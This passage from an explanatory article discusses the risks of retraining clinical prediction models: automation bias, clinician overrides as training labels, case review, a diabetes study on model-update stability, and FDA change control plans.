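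Deference causes the opposite error. Hatherley and Sparrow describe automation bias, in which people rely on a computer's output instead of looking carefully for information themselves. If doctors confirm false alerts because they trust the model, its mistakes become labels for the next version. Such trust could explain many of the 14 false alerts that daytime doctors confirm out of every 100. Hatherley and Sparrow also suggest that doctors may try to shape how a model changes. A doctor who wants fewer alerts about a certain kind of patient could override all of them, including the correct ones.

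Independent case review can help show whether clinicians' responses to alerts reflect knowledge or habit. The hospital would take a random sample of confirmed and overridden alerts, and add some patients who had no alert, since the recorded responses don't cover them. Two clinicians who were not involved in the case would read each chart as it stood at the time, without seeing the score, the response or the outcome, and judge whether the patient needed the action.

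If the reviewers mostly agree with daytime overrides but not with night-time ones, developers could keep the daytime labels and discard the night-time ones. If the reviewers reject many alerts that doctors confirmed, the doctors may be deferring to the model. The reviewers could defer to it too, so they should not know what it predicted.

Reviewers see only the chart, however, so they may reject an override based on something the doctor saw at the bedside. If the doctor records a short reason at the time, such as "fast pulse is normal for her", reviewers can assess it. Without a reason, they could remove the knowledge that the hospital hoped to add.

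A hospital can also look at what happened to patients whose alerts clinicians overrode and who then received no extra treatment. If 30% of all alerts are correct but only 5% of these patients deteriorate, clinicians are identifying false alerts better than chance. If about 30% deteriorate, they are doing no better than if they had ignored alerts at random. This check needs no reviewers, but it works only if the patients went untreated, and a doctor may override an alert and then quietly watch the patient more closely.

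### When to leave the model alone

Retraining can change predictions for individual patients even when nobody has acted on the model. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied this in 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would include more than three episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared ways of updating the model.

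| Update method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Retraining on the latest batch only | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Retraining on a random sample of all earlier batches | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Retraining on all earlier batches | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Retraining on the latest batch alone was no better than leaving the model unchanged. It also made predictions less consistent and tended to widen the differences in error rates between patient groups. In the simulations of feedback loops, relying on the newest records was among the most harmful ways to update. There is little reason to do it unless something fundamental has changed, such as the hospital's record system.

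Between one version and the next, up to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk. If 5% flipped on the invented ward of 1,000 patients and the number of alerts stayed at 135, about 25 patients would lose their alert and 25 others would gain one. Nearly one alert in five would then be for a different patient, even though the AUROC might hardly change.

Unstable predictions were more common among older children, girls, and children from families with lower incomes or less education. They affected 5.4% of patients from lower-income families and 3.6% from higher-income ones. The sample was small, so each percentage depends on a few people, but a hospital can easily run the same check on its own data.

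Bilionis and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to update their models and monitor the updates. Their data probably exaggerate the benefit of updating, because each dataset had only 99 to 181 patients. An average batch had about 17 to 30, so the model without updates started with very little data. A hospital whose first model used tens of thousands of patients would gain much less from updating. The study also leaves out the feedback loop, which would add to the harm from retraining.

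Frequent updates make it harder for clinicians to know how much to trust a score. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a model may change faster than clinicians can adapt to it. A nurse who has learned over six months that the alerts are often wrong about patients with chronic lung disease can't assume this is still true after an update.

A hospital should therefore hold off retraining if successful treatment could explain the model's apparent decline and the hospital has neither held-out patients nor good records of what clinicians did. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low in data that the model has not affected, recalibration may be enough, and it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Before releasing a fully retrained model, the hospital can run it silently beside the old one and have clinicians review the charts of patients whose predictions flipped. If the new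 version isn't clearly right more often, any improvement may not be worth the disruption.

Naive updating, without these precautions, is safe if nobody acts on the predictions, as when surgeons use a score only to tell patients what to expect.

### Rules on changing a model in use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

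The idea developed from an earlier FDA proposal for "algorithm change protocols". Hatherley and Sparrow recount that critics found little in the proposal about how to monitor the changing models, and that the FDA even suggested in it that manufacturers might do the monitoring themselves. According to Bilionis and colleagues, manufacturers report retraining few approved AI devices after release, so there is little experience of how well such plans work.

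A change control plan doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning its own effects. A manufacturer could promise to retrain every year on the latest records and to release the new version only if it predicts those records well. A naively updated model could easily pass that test, because the training and test data would contain the same treatment effects. In 2021, *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* made a similar criticism of the FDA's earlier proposal.

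If each hospital retrains its own copy of a model, the copies can also become different from one another. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that regulators would then need to monitor every copy, which would be slow and expensive. Training one shared model on data from all the hospitals avoids this, but the model may be less accurate for types of patients that are common at one hospital and rare elsewhere.

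A hospital buying a model with such a plan should ask where the retraining data will come from, whether the model influenced those patients' care, and whether the test data include patients whose clinicians never saw a score. It should also ask for notice of each update, so staff know when their experience with the old version may no longer apply.
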